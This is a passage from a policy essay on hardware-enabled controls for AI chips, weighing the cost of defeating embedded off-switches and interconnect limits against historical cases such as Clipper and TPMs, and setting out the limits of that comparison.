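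Rohlf makes the same distinction. If all chips share a software flaw, one discovery can defeat the controls on all of them, so he wants a design in which the cost of defeating the controls rises at least in proportion to the number of chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes to do this by putting thousands of security blocks in each chip, each of which would check separately whether the chip has permission to run. An attacker could not then get around the checks by altering the chip at a single point. But if all the blocks had the same design mistake, an attacker might still be able to exploit it on every chip.

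O'Gara and colleagues suggest using a variety of chip designs, so that a flaw in one exposes only a fraction of all chips. In the example, if the 10,000 chips were split equally among ten designs and each design needed its own $5 million flaw, the cost would rise from $500 to $5,000 per chip. But the maker would have to develop and test ten designs.

Even a $5,000 alteration might not deter many buyers, because it would add only an eighth to the price of a $40,000 chip. The risk of ruining the chip could matter as much. If one alteration in ten destroyed the chip, ten attempts would cost $450,000 and leave nine working chips at $50,000 each, so the failures would add another $5,000 per working chip. Whether a buyer would pay $50,000 depends on the cost of renting chips abroad or buying a rival product.

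Some rules don't benefit from this difference between chips and films. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have proposed chips that can exchange data quickly only within a fixed group, so that buyers could not combine them into a supercomputer for training AI. O'Gara and colleagues warn that owners might defeat such a limit by compromising only a few of the chips, in which case a high cost per chip would be much less of an obstacle.

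A trained AI model is also a file, and anyone who has it can copy it as easily as a film. Every chip that stays under control helps limit a rival country's total computing power. But a control meant to prevent anyone from training a certain kind of dangerous model fails as soon as someone has freed enough chips to train one. CNAS expects better chips and algorithms to keep reducing the hardware needed for any given capability, so the number of chips required is likely to fall.

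### Limits of the comparison

The eleven cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. Film studios wanted the protection in six of them, so the patterns in the table may reflect the film industry as much as the hardware. Almost every case also had several causes acting at once. Clipper, for example, had a distrusted key holder, a secret cipher, cheaper competitors and a flaw, and even the people involved disagree about which mattered most. Because the cases are so few and differ in so many ways, it is easy to find a rule that fits all eleven but would fail on another case.

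These cases are also well known, often because they caused a public fight. Hardware that works without incident gets less attention. CNAS admits that government-imposed mechanisms have a "checkered history", but notes that similar hardware is common in defence, consumer electronics and finance. O'Gara and colleagues mention Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licences to unlock some processor features. Including more such products would probably make the hardware look more reliable. But attackers may also have defeated some of this hardware without telling anyone, and those failures would be missing from the public record too.

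The choice of comparison also affects the conclusion. RAND compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering because people already use such analogies to justify particular ways of governing AI. Encryption was hard to control partly because software is easy to copy. AI chips are more like nuclear material in that they are physical, scarce and hard to make, although far more companies want to buy AI chips.

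Finally, these cases are not a fair test of mandates because the degree of compulsion varied too much. Both statutes that took effect required only narrow, inexpensive controls. No law in the table imposed broad and expensive controls on unwilling companies, so it is unclear how such a law would have worked out. None of this hardware had to enforce a rule against a foreign state inside that state's own territory. The closest parallel is China's refusal to rely on standard TPMs, but a substitute for a TPM is much easier to build than one for Nvidia's best chips.
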